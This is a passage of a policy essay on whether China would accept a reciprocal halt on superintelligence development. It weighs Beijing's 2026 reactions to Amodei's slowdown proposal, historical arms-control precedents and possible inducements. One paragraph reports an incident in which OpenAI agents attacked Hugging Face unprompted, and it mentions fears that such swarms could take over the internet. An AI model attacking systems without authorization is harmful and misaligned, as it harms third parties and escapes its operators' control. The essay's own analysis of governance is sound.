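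The weakness of MIRI's reply is that it needs governments to agree about the danger. MIRI thinks the argument is easy to follow, but many people who have heard it put the risk far below certainty. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the risks the same way, and acknowledge that different perceptions would change the results. Suppose Washington puts the risk at 15% and Beijing puts it at 2%. With a 27% chance of winning, C = 1 and a frozen gap worth 0.2, the race is worth 0.24 to Beijing, so it refuses to halt. With an even chance of winning, the race is worth 0.47, and the halt falls much further short.

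Persuasion would also be difficult because the leading state has an obvious motive to exaggerate the danger. If American officials said that everyone must stop while America was ahead, Beijing could reasonably suspect a trick. But the leading state also gives up the most by stopping, which would help its credibility. A government that agreed to abandon a race it expected to win would probably believe its own warnings. This would be much less convincing if Beijing thought the Americans were worried about being overtaken.

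If some governments remain unconvinced, MIRI proposes that the others pressure them, with military force as a last resort. It cites the American strike on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025 as a precedent. That precedent would be of little use if the unconvinced government were Beijing, which MIRI counts on to help apply the pressure.

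## How Beijing has answered American calls to slow down

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on AI companies to slow down, which partly tested the third premise. Chinese officials and state newspapers attacked the idea within two days. Their replies leave little doubt that Beijing would refuse a slowdown designed to keep China behind, but they are weak evidence of how it would respond to a halt binding both countries, because Amodei had not proposed one.

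### What Amodei asked for

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI systems had begun helping to build their successors, which he feared could outrun people's ability to understand and control them. The second was an incident in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. He worried that within six to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet.

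He proposed three steps, not necessarily in order. AI companies would let outside evaluators work among their staff, with roughly the access of an employee. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. The United States and other democracies would also try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Any such agreement would have to deal with the risk of secret violations, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*

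Amodei wrote that pacing AI did not mean halting it. He wanted to slow down "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". He also asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the machines that make them, as Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. In the same report, he called for a crackdown on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* adds that he backed stronger protection against model theft and measures against unauthorised distillation.

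This plan pairs the slowdown with chip controls because tighter controls on China give American companies more time for safety work. If American companies are six months ahead and slow to half speed while China continues at full speed, their lead shrinks by half a month every month and disappears after a year. If chip controls also hold China to half speed, the lead stays at six months and the slowdown can last as long as the controls work.

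If American AI companies slowed down, Chinese ones might slow somewhat too, even without new controls, because they learn so much from the Americans. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies would be 13 to 14 months behind, instead of six or seven, if they could not follow the American leaders. It concludes that the United States could slow down and probably stay ahead, and might not need an agreement with China to do so.

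Amodei said openly that he wanted the United States to keep its lead, and Anthropic had already argued that democracies should avoid making it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. Chinese critics could therefore find this motive in public statements.

### The official replies

Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun responded on Monday 14 September, two days after the essay appeared. He said that all parties should promote the open and inclusive development of AI, and that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper global governance (Chen 2026, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*). This is the clearest official position in the record, but Guo was criticising how the Americans had made their case and did not say whether China would ever agree to slow down. His emphasis on development suggests that a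 halt would be awkward for the ministry to endorse.

The commerce ministry, which handles China's side of the dispute over chip exports, was harsher. Stan quotes it telling the state-run Global Times that the essay was "further proof" that Washington wanted "technological hegemony in AI". She notes that the ministry was treating a chief executive's blog post as White House policy. The ministry's quotation warrants some caution, because two other Global Times articles from the same week, by Chen and by Qi, report only the foreign ministry's reply.

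China's minister of state security, the head of its main civilian intelligence agency, published an article the same weekend in a magazine run by the internet regulator. He wrote that some countries were using their advantages in AI, and talk of national security, to restrict other states' access to advanced technology. The Insider, a Russian news site summarising the Washington Post, presents the article as a response to the slowdown proposal. But the passage it quotes is about American export controls and does not mention Amodei, and the minister may well have written the article before Amodei's essay came out.

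The minister's article is still useful evidence about the third premise. A senior security official believes Washington is already using its advantage against China, which raises L, Beijing's expected loss from a preserved gap. A government that thinks this way will worry about what its rival might do with a lead frozen for 30 years.

### What the state press and Chinese experts added

State newspapers said much more than the ministries did. The newspapers usually stay within limits the government accepts, but an editorial or a quotation from a professor does not commit Beijing to anything.

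A 14 September editorial in the state-owned China Daily called the appeals by Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses 'self-serving' AI slowdown call*. It compared their plan to a club that drafts its membership rules before announcing the guest list. Much of this complaint is about exclusion, which negotiators could fix by inviting China to help write the rules. The editorial also said the two countries should cooperate where neither could manage the consequences alone, and welcomed the AI talks planned for later that month.

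Xin Qiang, who studies the United States at Fudan University in Shanghai, came closest to stating the objection that a halt favours the leader. He told Chen that nobody should use AI governance to "lock in existing technological advantages" or to hold other countries back. This shows that lock-in is a Chinese concern, not just one that Western sceptics attribute to Beijing. But Xin was also arguing for common rules and basic safeguards, and he thought the American wish to win was hindering them.

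Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, doubted that there would be any slowdown. AI companies "all want others to slow down while they keep running", he told Qi. Inspectors in American data centres could do a lot to ease this worry about cheating, but they would do nothing about Xin's concern.

The other experts mostly attacked the combination of cooperation and containment. According to Stan, Xiang Ligang, a technology policy commentator, told the Global Times that Amodei accepted the need to work with China eventually while trying to restrict its chips, computing power and models. Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, observed that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Zhou Mi, a trade researcher, thought the Americans were assuming that others would treat them the way they would treat others. He wanted the major economies to coordinate.

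None of these people discussed a treaty under which American companies would also have to stop. Under such a treaty, Xiang's charge of inconsistency would mostly disappear, and so would Xiao's point about commercial motives, since a company that had to stop training new models would gain little from it. Xin's point would remain if the treaty left the best American models in use and prevented China from matching them.

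### Chinese warnings about losing control of AI

On the day of the China Daily editorial, China's standards agency, under the guidance of the internet regulator, released an updated AI safety framework with a warning that closely resembled one of Amodei's. The framework warned that AI was showing a tendency towards "recursive self-improvement", and that people should be vigilant about whether the technology's speed and direction might exceed human control, according to The Straits Times.

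President Xi Jinping has used similar language. At the launch of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a new Chinese-led body, he called for taking AI's risks seriously and ensuring that AI "is always under human control". Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) argues that the Party has selfish reasons to mean this. A rogue AI that caused chaos across China could threaten the Party's rule, and Chinese leaders probably think such a system would come from a rushed American laboratory. That would give them a reason to want a treaty that restrains American companies, even if they trust their own.

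The size of that gain depends on how likely they think a disaster is, and neither Xi nor the standards agency gave a number. In the earlier example with an even chance of winning, a trailing state would accept a frozen gap only if it put the risk of catastrophe above 20%. Officials who put the risk at 2% could still sincerely call for vigilance. The framework shows that parts of the Chinese bureaucracy are worried, but writing a standard about a danger is a much smaller commitment than giving up frontier training to avoid it.

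Some Chinese scientists have gone further. In March 2024, Chinese and Western researchers meeting in Beijing, including the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao, agreed on several red lines for AI. One was that no system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. Zeng Yi has gone further still by defending the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence.

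The 2024 red line would stop the runaway progress that both Amodei and the Chinese standards agency describe, but companies could still train larger models by ordinary means. A scientist could therefore support the red line and still reject the training limit in MIRI's draft. If Chinese leaders ever want a halt, they can cite these respected domestic researchers, but the researchers can't commit the government to one.

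### The right to develop, and conditions for talking

Long before Amodei's essay, Beijing's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 declared that every country has an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever its size, strength or social system. It also opposed exclusive groups that obstruct others. A Chinese ambassador promoted the initiative again at a United Nations meeting in Geneva in July 2026, where he spoke of bridging divides in AI, according to Chen.

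This principle conflicts with a freeze, which would leave China with less than the United States. It fits much better with a ceiling that every country would have the right to reach. Chinese diplomats could present a common limit as equality between nations, but they would find it harder to explain why a poor country with no AI industry should accept a limit that only a few countries had come near.

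Around the start of September, the state broadcaster China Central Television (CCTV) published a post setting two conditions for discussing AI with the United States. According to the Center for American Progress, the two sides would first have to separate genuine security threats from technological competition, and Washington would have to prove that any rules bound American companies as effectively as Chinese ones. Observers widely read the post as a signal before the coming talks. CCTV also singled out Anthropic and asked why the United States had not investigated its own companies and subjected them to outside audits before asking China to restrict its models.

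The think tank also quotes a Chinese proposal for "joint testing and possible regulation" of the most dangerous AI abilities. The proposal comes from a broadcaster's post, not a government offer, and leaves only a narrow opening for agreement. But it allows for rules that would apply to both countries, provided they address danger and are not used to gain a commercial advantage.

CCTV's first condition could help or hinder a halt, depending on how Beijing used it. If the two governments agreed that uncontrolled self-improvement was a genuine threat, they would have a basis for limiting it. But American and Chinese officials could argue for years about where competition ends, especially since Chinese experts define "loss of control" in many different ways. A training limit like MIRI's covers much ordinary commercial work as well as dangerous work, so Chinese negotiators could say it failed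 to meet the condition.

The second condition is easier to meet, because the joint inspections in MIRI's draft are a much stronger guarantee than the audits CCTV asked for. Persuading Washington to accept them would probably be harder than persuading Beijing.

### The talks between the two governments

The governments kept talking despite the quarrel over Amodei's essay. After Xi's visit to Washington in late September, the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for reporting incidents. The name overstates the focus on superintelligence, because "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI in general, and the Chinese government called the same arrangement the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions. Both promise an exchange of views on risks and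 benefits, but neither limits what anyone may build.

It was also unclear which incidents the incident channel would cover or what each side would have to tell the other, Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. In a speech on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in command of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also warned against illusions about the two countries' differences. VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, pointed out that he did not say whether the incident channel was working yet.

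On 16 November, the United States further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen three days later. In an interview afterwards, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He also said that American laboratories had to keep their lead, and that the H200, Nvidia's second-tier AI chip, was still the best one China could buy.

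No written statement after the talks included the military understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Neither side has explained how it would work, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Rediff (2026) quotes a report by the Chinese news agency Xinhua that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control". Xi's wording is broader than a rule about military operations, but less definite.

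These talks bear on the third premise. Xi went ahead with the discussion even though Washington had tightened its chip controls just before the meeting, which suggests that Beijing doesn't regard the controls as a reason to refuse all cooperation on AI. But the agreements required almost nothing of China. It gave up no models, chips or research, and admitted no inspectors. A government can accept a hotline and still be completely opposed to a halt.

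The American and Chinese militaries have struggled to agree on simpler things. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that in November they were still working on a memorandum about preventing accidents, and that progress had been slow amid disagreement among American officials. Elbridge Colby, the official in the title, said in early December that Washington was open to some kind of deal with Beijing but insisted on a favourable balance of power in the region. Trump and Xi were due to meet within days, for the fourth time that year.

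### Whether anyone has offered Beijing a halt

The published results of the 2026 talks contain no proposal for a reciprocal halt, and the Trump administration probably did not make one in private. Bessent had dismissed the idea on 8 September: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." At the Shenzhen summit, Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA. The Center for American Progress had urged American officials to ask China directly whether it was open to ways of slowing development, but it is unclear from the two governments' announcements whether anyone did.

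*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published at the end of November, also opposed a halt. It called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly on the grounds that authoritarian states must not build it first. Amodei still wanted the United States to seek coordination with China on safety without loosening export controls.

His plan and the MIRI draft treaty would therefore treat China very differently:

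| | Amodei's plan | MIRI's draft treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Who slows down | Companies in democracies, and China if it agrees | The United States and China together |
| Development of frontier models | Continues more slowly | Mostly stops |
| American lead | Preserved on purpose | Old models keep it, but nobody may build superintelligence first |
| Sales of AI chips to China | No powerful chips | Approval presumed between members |
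| China's role in the rules | None until governments coordinate globally | Equal to America's |

Beijing's rejection of the plan in Amodei's essay is probably only weak evidence that it would refuse a reciprocal halt, because a government willing to accept such a halt would probably have rejected the essay's plan too. Suppose the chance of a hostile reply to the essay was 95% if Beijing would refuse every halt, and 85% if it would accept a reciprocal one. Someone who started out thinking refusal and acceptance equally likely should then raise the probability of refusal from 50% to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.85), or about 53%.

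A refusal of MIRI's terms would be much stronger evidence that Beijing opposes every halt. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a government opposed to every halt would refuse those terms, and a 20% chance that one open to a halt would. Someone who thought it 50% likely that Beijing opposes every halt should then raise that to about 82% after a refusal. These percentages are only illustrative, but they show why it matters so much which plan was rejected.

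The September replies therefore offer little direct support for Bessent's claim that the Chinese won't pause. Chinese commentators make a similar argument about American companies, that they won't really slow down. Each side can cite the other's expected refusal as a reason to keep going, without having to find out whether the other would refuse.

Supportive statements from Beijing are weak evidence that China would accept a halt, because a Chinese leader would call for human control of AI whether or not he was prepared to stop training frontier models. A better test would be to ask for a substantial concession, such as a trial in which foreign inspectors visit a Chinese data centre and Chinese inspectors visit an American one on the same terms.

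### What public statements can hide

Chinese officials have reason to sound less interested in a halt than they are, because in a negotiation the United States would have to offer more to a reluctant partner than to an eager one. An official who wanted a deal might start by complaining about American hegemony and chip controls. The government may also be divided. The commerce ministry deals with companies hurt by export controls, while the people who drafted the safety framework were asked to think about technology getting out of control. Outsiders cannot easily tell whose opinion would prevail.

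Chinese officials also have reasons to sound more cooperative than they are. Calls for inclusive governance appeal to countries that resent American dominance. And while Washington refuses to negotiate limits, Beijing can appear responsible without having to accept any itself.

Beijing's public tone toward Washington can be much warmer than its experts' expectations. At the Asia-Pacific leaders' forum in Shenzhen in November, Xi described relations with the United States as stable and positive. But according to Minval Politika's Russian-language summary of a *Foreign Affairs* article, many Chinese foreign policy specialists remained pessimistic, and the tacit consensus in Beijing was that American hostility would return after Trump left office, if not sooner. The summary describes a Chinese strategy of using Trump's remaining two years to secure gains that might survive a later downturn in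 relations.

Chinese leaders who expect a more hostile American president might want a treaty limiting the United States before that president takes office. But they would also have to assume that the new president would inherit the larger stock of chips and could withdraw from the treaty. A halt that let China catch up before then would worry them less.

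## Earlier treaties between unequal parties

Weaker states have often signed treaties that kept them weaker. In 1922, Japan accepted a battle fleet three-fifths the size of America's, and most of the world has promised never to build nuclear weapons while five countries keep theirs. These cases rule out the simplest version of the objection, that a state never accepts limits while it is behind. However, the Soviet Union in 1946 and China in 1963 rejected nuclear agreements when they had no bomb of their own, and each tested one within just over three years.

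### The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan

In June 1946, only the United States had atomic bombs. Bernard Baruch, its representative at the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage every nuclear activity dangerous to world security and license the rest. Under his plan, no great power could use its Security Council veto to protect a country that broke the rules.

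In his speech to the commission, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch promised that the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones, but only after the controls were working. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, point out that the plan required a survey of Soviet resources as a first step, with nothing comparable from the Americans at that stage. Washington could have learned where the Soviet uranium was and then backed out. Moscow would have had to reveal how far its scientists had got and how much uranium and thorium it had before the Americans decided whether to continue. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, complained at the time that these two secrets were Moscow's only bargaining chips.

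Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered five days later with a plan in the opposite order. Every country would destroy its bombs within three months of the treaty taking effect, and each would punish violations under its own laws. This would have disarmed the United States at once, while the Soviet Union had no bombs to give up. The two sides argued for six months without either changing its position, according to *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the bomb.

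In October, the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, condemned Baruch's plan as a device for keeping the American monopoly, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's papers. His objection was essentially the same as the one that a halt on superintelligence would lock in the American lead. When the commission voted in December, ten members supported the plan and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Without Soviet support the plan failed, because Moscow had a veto in the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949, four years after the first American test. By then, the American stockpile had grown from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 100.

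It is hard to tell how much the unequal terms contributed to the refusal. Stalin had launched a crash programme to build a bomb ten months before Baruch spoke, and Gromyko concluded decades later that Stalin would never have given it up. The Americans had doubts too, because they were bringing their troops home and wanted the bomb to deter the Soviet army in Europe, according to OSTI's *international control*, part of a US Department of Energy history. Zaidi and Dafoe think inspections thorough enough to satisfy Washington would probably have looked to Moscow like a threat to its existence, and they doubt that better policymaking would have saved the plan.

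Soviet statements became friendlier during the talks. In October, a scientific adviser warned that Moscow seemed to oppose verification altogether. But later that month Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary, and in November he approved a proposal for special inspection bodies. The Soviet bomb programme continued meanwhile, which is a reason to be cautious about Xi's calls to keep AI under human control.

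MIRI's draft would avoid the worst feature of Baruch's 1946 plan, because the United States and China would declare their chips and stop large training runs on the same timetable. But the United States would keep its best models, much as it would have kept its bombs during the early stages of Baruch's plan.

### Japan and the Washington Naval Treaty

The treaty that the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed in February 1922 openly gave its members unequal limits. According to the text in ibiblio's *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), the United States and Britain could each have 525,000 tons of capital ships, mostly battleships, while Japan could have 315,000. For aircraft carriers, the limits were 135,000 and 81,000 tons. Both of Japan's limits were 60% of the American ones.

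This was slightly better than what Japan already had. When the talks began, Japan had 55% of America's capital ships but only 18% of its GDP, according to the encyclopedia article *Washington Naval Treaty*. If both countries had then spent the same share of their income on battleships, at the same prices, Japan's fleet would have moved towards 18% of America's. The treaty therefore restrained the richer country more. Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister who led Japan's delegation, recognised that the Americans would have to cut their fleet, making it less of a threat in the Pacific, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*.

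Japan also got a promise about bases in Article XIX, which stopped the United States from building new fortifications or naval bases on most of its Pacific islands, including the Philippines and Guam, though not Hawaii. Britain accepted the same rule for Hong Kong, and Japan for Formosa (now Taiwan) and several island chains. A fleet that crosses an ocean is much weaker on arrival if it has no good base there. The military history blog Weapons and Warfare argues that the article made Japan the dominant military power in the region. If so, Japan gained superiority in the waters it cared about most in return for giving up formal equality.

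The negotiators also had to decide which ships counted as finished. The Americans wanted Japan to scrap the Mutsu, its newest battleship, because they considered it incomplete. Japan kept it, and in return the United States could finish two more battleships and Britain could build two new ones. Governments negotiating a halt could easily have the same argument about half-finished training runs.

The Washington Naval Treaty took effect in August 1923. In 1930, the parties agreed not to start building replacement battleships before the end of 1936, according to NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*. But some Japanese officers had always opposed the ratio because they thought war with the United States was inevitable, and their influence grew in the early 1930s. In December 1934, Japan gave notice that it would withdraw. The treaty required two years'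 notice and could end no earlier than 31 December 1936. Japan left on that date, which ended the treaty for all parties.

Of the five cases, this is the best precedent for a deal with China, since Japan was a serious rival and signed while it was behind. But Katō expected Japan to do worse in an open race, and Chinese leaders may not expect the same for China. The treaty also lasted only a little over 13 years, and MIRI's halt might need to last several decades.

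### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 set different rules for countries depending on when they first exploded a nuclear device. UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that did so before 1 January 1967. Only the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China qualified. Every other member promises never to acquire nuclear weapons and accepts inspections of its civilian nuclear material by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The treaty does not require the five nuclear powers to accept inspections, and any of them that belongs to the treaty can block an amendment.

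In return, Article IV gives all members a right to civilian nuclear energy and promises them the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge. Article VI commits every member to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament, but it sets no deadline, which makes the commitment much weaker. NTI's *understanding the text of the treaty* describes the preamble's commitment to disarmament as vague.

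The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty provided for a conference after 25 years to decide how long it should continue, which gave the members without nuclear weapons a chance to demand more from those that had them. In May 1995, the members extended it indefinitely, although the nuclear powers still had their weapons. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and they built their own bombs. North Korea joined, then left and built bombs too.

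Many countries probably accepted these terms partly because their main worry was a neighbour. A country gains a lot from a promise that its neighbours won't build nuclear weapons, even if a distant superpower keeps thousands. This makes the treaty a good precedent for how smaller countries might respond to a halt led by the United States and China, but a poor one for how China might respond, because its main competitor in AI is the country that would keep the lead.

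China never accepted the inferior status either. It had tested its first bomb in October 1964, a little over two years before the Non-Proliferation Treaty's cut-off date, so it could join as one of the five privileged members. It did not join until 1992, and when it did, it kept all its nuclear weapons and promised not to help other countries get them.

### China's answers to two test bans

China's record on nuclear testing is more relevant, because the country twice had to decide whether to join a test ban, first before it had a bomb and again long afterwards.

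In July 1963, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and underwater. Six days later, China, which had not yet tested a bomb, called for all nuclear weapons to be banned and destroyed and for a summit of all the world's governments, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Government Statement on the Complete Prohibition and Total Destruction of Nuclear Weapons*. China never signed the partial ban, and it tested its first bomb less than 15 months after the three powers agreed to the treaty.

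This resembles the Soviet answer to Baruch. Both trailing states called for far more radical terms than the leaders were offering, under which the leaders would have given up their weapons and the trailing states nothing they yet had. If Beijing responded to a proposed halt by demanding that America first destroy its best models and chips, this history would suggest that it wanted time to catch up. But the demand could also be an opening bid, and America could find out by making a counter-offer.

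Formal talks on a ban on all nuclear tests began in January 1994. China took part but continued to test. The Independent reported in June 1996 that China had wanted an exemption for "peaceful" explosions and had insisted that it would keep testing until the treaty took effect. China dropped both demands that month. According to the statement published by the IAEA, it announced that it would carry out one more test before September, to ensure the safety of its weapons, and then stop.

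China conducted its last nuclear test, its 45th according to Nuclear Weapon Archive, on 29 July 1996. It began a moratorium the next day and signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty on 24 September, along with the other four recognised nuclear powers. In its announcement, which the IAEA circulated as *INFCIRC/522* (1996), China described the moratorium as a response to the appeals of countries without nuclear weapons and declared that it had established a "capable and effective nuclear self-defense force".

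China was still far behind the United States, which had carried out more than 1,000 tests, over 20 times as many, and presumably knew much more about weapon design as a result. China waited until it thought it had enough, not until it reached parity. The other powers tolerated the delay. In its *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1996), the White House regretted the final test but welcomed the moratorium, because all five recognised nuclear powers had now promised to stop testing.

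India was further behind than China and did not sign the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. It had tested once, in 1974, and was one of three countries that voted against the treaty at the United Nations, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. It tested again in 1998. The difference between India and China fits the idea that a state becomes willing to stop testing once it has what it needs, though India also bordered a nuclear-armed China and a hostile Pakistan.

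China's signature is weaker evidence than a binding commitment would be. The treaty has never taken effect, partly because neither China nor the United States has ratified it.

### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits CFCs and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Rich countries had used most of these chemicals. Poorer countries used little but expected to need far more as their people bought refrigerators, so a freeze at existing levels would have been hard on them.

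The protocol was easier on the countries that were behind. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person could delay the cuts for ten years and increase their use up to that level in the meantime. This gave them a temporary ceiling well above where they started, but China still did not join. In 1990, the members created a fund, paid for by the rich countries, to cover the cost of switching to other chemicals, and China joined the following year. This suggests that the extra time was not enough for China and that the money helped.

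China had less to fear from being behind in CFCs than in AI. No country could use a large supply of CFCs to threaten a rival, and other chemicals could do the same job. The CFC industry was also much smaller. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* compares a CFC market of about $10 billion with Nvidia's stock market value of $4 trillion in 2025, though market size and company value are different measures. The talk roughly estimates that the AI industry is around 30 times larger than the CFC industry was.

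### What made trailing states join

The table compares the cases side by side. It includes China's refusal in 1963 because China faced a similar ban 33 years later, which makes the two decisions the closest thing to a controlled comparison.

| Agreement and weaker side | Was the inequality permanent? | What the weaker side would receive | Could it catch up first? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, Soviet Union | No, but there was no date for ending it | American disarmament at the end | No | Refused |
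| Naval treaty, Japan | Until at least the end of 1936 | A smaller American fleet and limits on bases | No | Signed, then left |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without the bomb | Yes, since 1995 | Civilian technology, a disarmament pledge and fewer armed neighbours | No | Nearly all joined |
| Partial test ban of 1963, China | No end date | An end to most kinds of test by its rivals | No | Refused |
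| Comprehensive test ban of 1996, China | The rules were equal, but the leaders had more test data | An end to its rivals' tests | Yes, far enough for its own purposes | Signed, never ratified |
| Montreal Protocol, China | No | Ten more years and money | Partly, during the delay | Joined |

The permanence of an inequality does not seem to decide whether a state joins a treaty. Countries without nuclear weapons accepted an inequality that might never end, while the Soviet Union refused one that was supposed to be temporary. Permanence may matter more for whether a state stays. In 1922 Japan signed a treaty that was good for it, but came to resent the treaty's ratio as Japanese politics changed. A treaty that let China reach a common ceiling would give later Chinese leaders less to resent.

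Every weaker state that joined received something it valued, but states seldom sign treaties that give them nothing, so the timing of the benefit is more informative. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened up to inspection first and waited for the Americans to disarm. The naval treaty gave both sides the same deadlines: six months to make most surplus ships unfit for war and 18 months to finish scrapping them. Katō could see the American fleet shrinking while Japan kept its side of the bargain.

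The chance to catch up seems to matter most among rivals. The Soviet Union in 1946 and China in 1963 both refused, each expecting to have its own bomb before long. Japan signed in 1922, when it was likely to fall further behind, and China signed in 1996, when it had enough weapons. These decisions fit the game theory described earlier, in which a trailing state has less reason to stop if it expects to catch up. But four decisions is a very small sample, and each has other possible explanations, such as Stalin's mistrust of the West.

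By this standard, China's position in AI is ambiguous. Its models are only about half a year behind America's, which makes it look like the China of 1963, when it was close to success. But it has only about a tenth of America's computing power, and in that respect it looks more like Japan in 1922. Chinese leaders would be more likely to accept a halt if they thought that chips would decide the race and that the American lead in chips would last.

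### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Scrapping a battleship is hard to fake. The naval treaty required owners to sink surplus ships, break them up or turn them into targets, and other governments could check that they had done so. A company, however, could delete an AI model and keep a copy on a few hard drives. Copying also makes some bargains easier. If the United States had given Japan a battleship, it would have had one fewer, but the United States could give China a copy of a model and still have its own.

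AI also changes much faster than warships did. Under the naval treaty, a country normally could not replace a battleship until it was 20 years old, so a limit in tons stayed mostly effective. The drafters still guarded against improvements by limiting guns to 16 inches and allowing no more than 3,000 tons to be added when an old ship was refitted, much as MIRI's draft limits further training of old models. The test ban took two years and eight months from the first formal talks to signature. If efficiency triples each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, an AI model trained at the end of such talks would match one trained with about 19 times as much compute at the start. China could not take three decades to finish its preparations, as it did with nuclear testing.

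It is also harder to know when a country has enough AI. Zaidi and Dafoe note that nuclear weapons add little strategic value once a country is sure it can retaliate after an attack, and they see no obvious such plateau for AI. China could stop after 45 tests because more tests would not have made it much safer. A halt might create an artificial plateau by stopping everyone at the same level, but Chinese leaders would have to trust that it would hold. That would be harder than in 1996, because nobody can measure a training run from thousands of kilometres away, as scientists in Canberra could when they estimated the size of China's last nuclear test.

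A halt on superintelligence would ban something no country has yet built, which none of the five treaties did. Neither Washington nor Beijing would have to give up a superintelligence first, so the problem that most divided the two sides in 1946 would not arise. If Chinese leaders shared MIRI's view that a superintelligence would kill its owner, a halt would be worth far more to them than a test ban was.

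China's leaders would have less reason to fear superintelligence than the delegates of 1946 had to fear the bomb. Everyone at the United Nations knew what had happened to Hiroshima, and Zaidi and Dafoe warn that future technologies may not provide such a visible example before governments try to control them. Katō could count the American battleships that would be scrapped in exchange for Japan's restraint, but much of what China would get from a halt is protection from a disaster that its leaders may not expect.

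## What a trailing state could be offered for joining

Even if a halt would leave China worse off, Beijing might still join if it were fully compensated. The fourth premise, that nothing on offer would be enough, is probably too pessimistic. Several of the usual inducements would mean little to China, but a veto over ending the halt, copies of older American models and a gradual supply of monitored chips could together make up for a moderate loss.

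A good offer would narrow the gap that worries Beijing, be acceptable to Washington, and be hard for the United States to take back later. It also wouldn't make a breakout much easier or spread dangerous AI to many more people. These aims conflict because China can't rely for 30 years on something the United States can switch off, but without an off switch, China could go on using it after breaking out of the treaty.

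### Access to AI infrastructure

MIRI's main inducement is access to AI infrastructure and its permitted uses, which Scher and colleagues call a "natural incentive" to join. Under their draft, only members could own large clusters of AI chips or the factories that make them. Members could also stop outsiders from renting chips or using AI models over the internet. Sanctions and visa bans would put more pressure on countries that stayed out.

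Membership would be a good deal for a country with few chips of its own. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, describes a similar scheme by Trager and others, in which an international organisation would certify countries that met its standards, and certified countries would restrict trade in AI products with the rest. According to the review, this would be a powerful incentive for other states if the United States and China took part.

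China would gain almost nothing from either scheme. It already has chips, strong AI companies and a growing chip industry, and if it stayed out, no coalition could exclude it. Permission to keep using its own chips under inspection would be little compensation for joining.

### More chips for China

Chinese officials have repeatedly complained about American chip controls, so lifting them is an obvious offer. MIRI's draft would presume approval for chip sales between members but would not require Washington to repeal its controls. A deal that explicitly lifted the controls in exchange for a halt seems to be only hypothetical so far.

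The difficulty is that chips bought for running old models could also train new ones. Suppose the United States has one million H100s and China has 100,000, and that a state breaking out of the treaty would need a training run of 10^28 FLOP to build superintelligence. That is 20 times the largest run known in 2025, though nobody knows the real figure. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, each H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second, which gives these times to finish the run:

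| Change in chip stocks | American chips | Chinese chips | American breakout | Chinese breakout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 3.8 months | 3.2 years |
| China buys 400,000 | 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 3.8 months | 7.6 months |
| China buys 900,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 3.8 months | 3.8 months |
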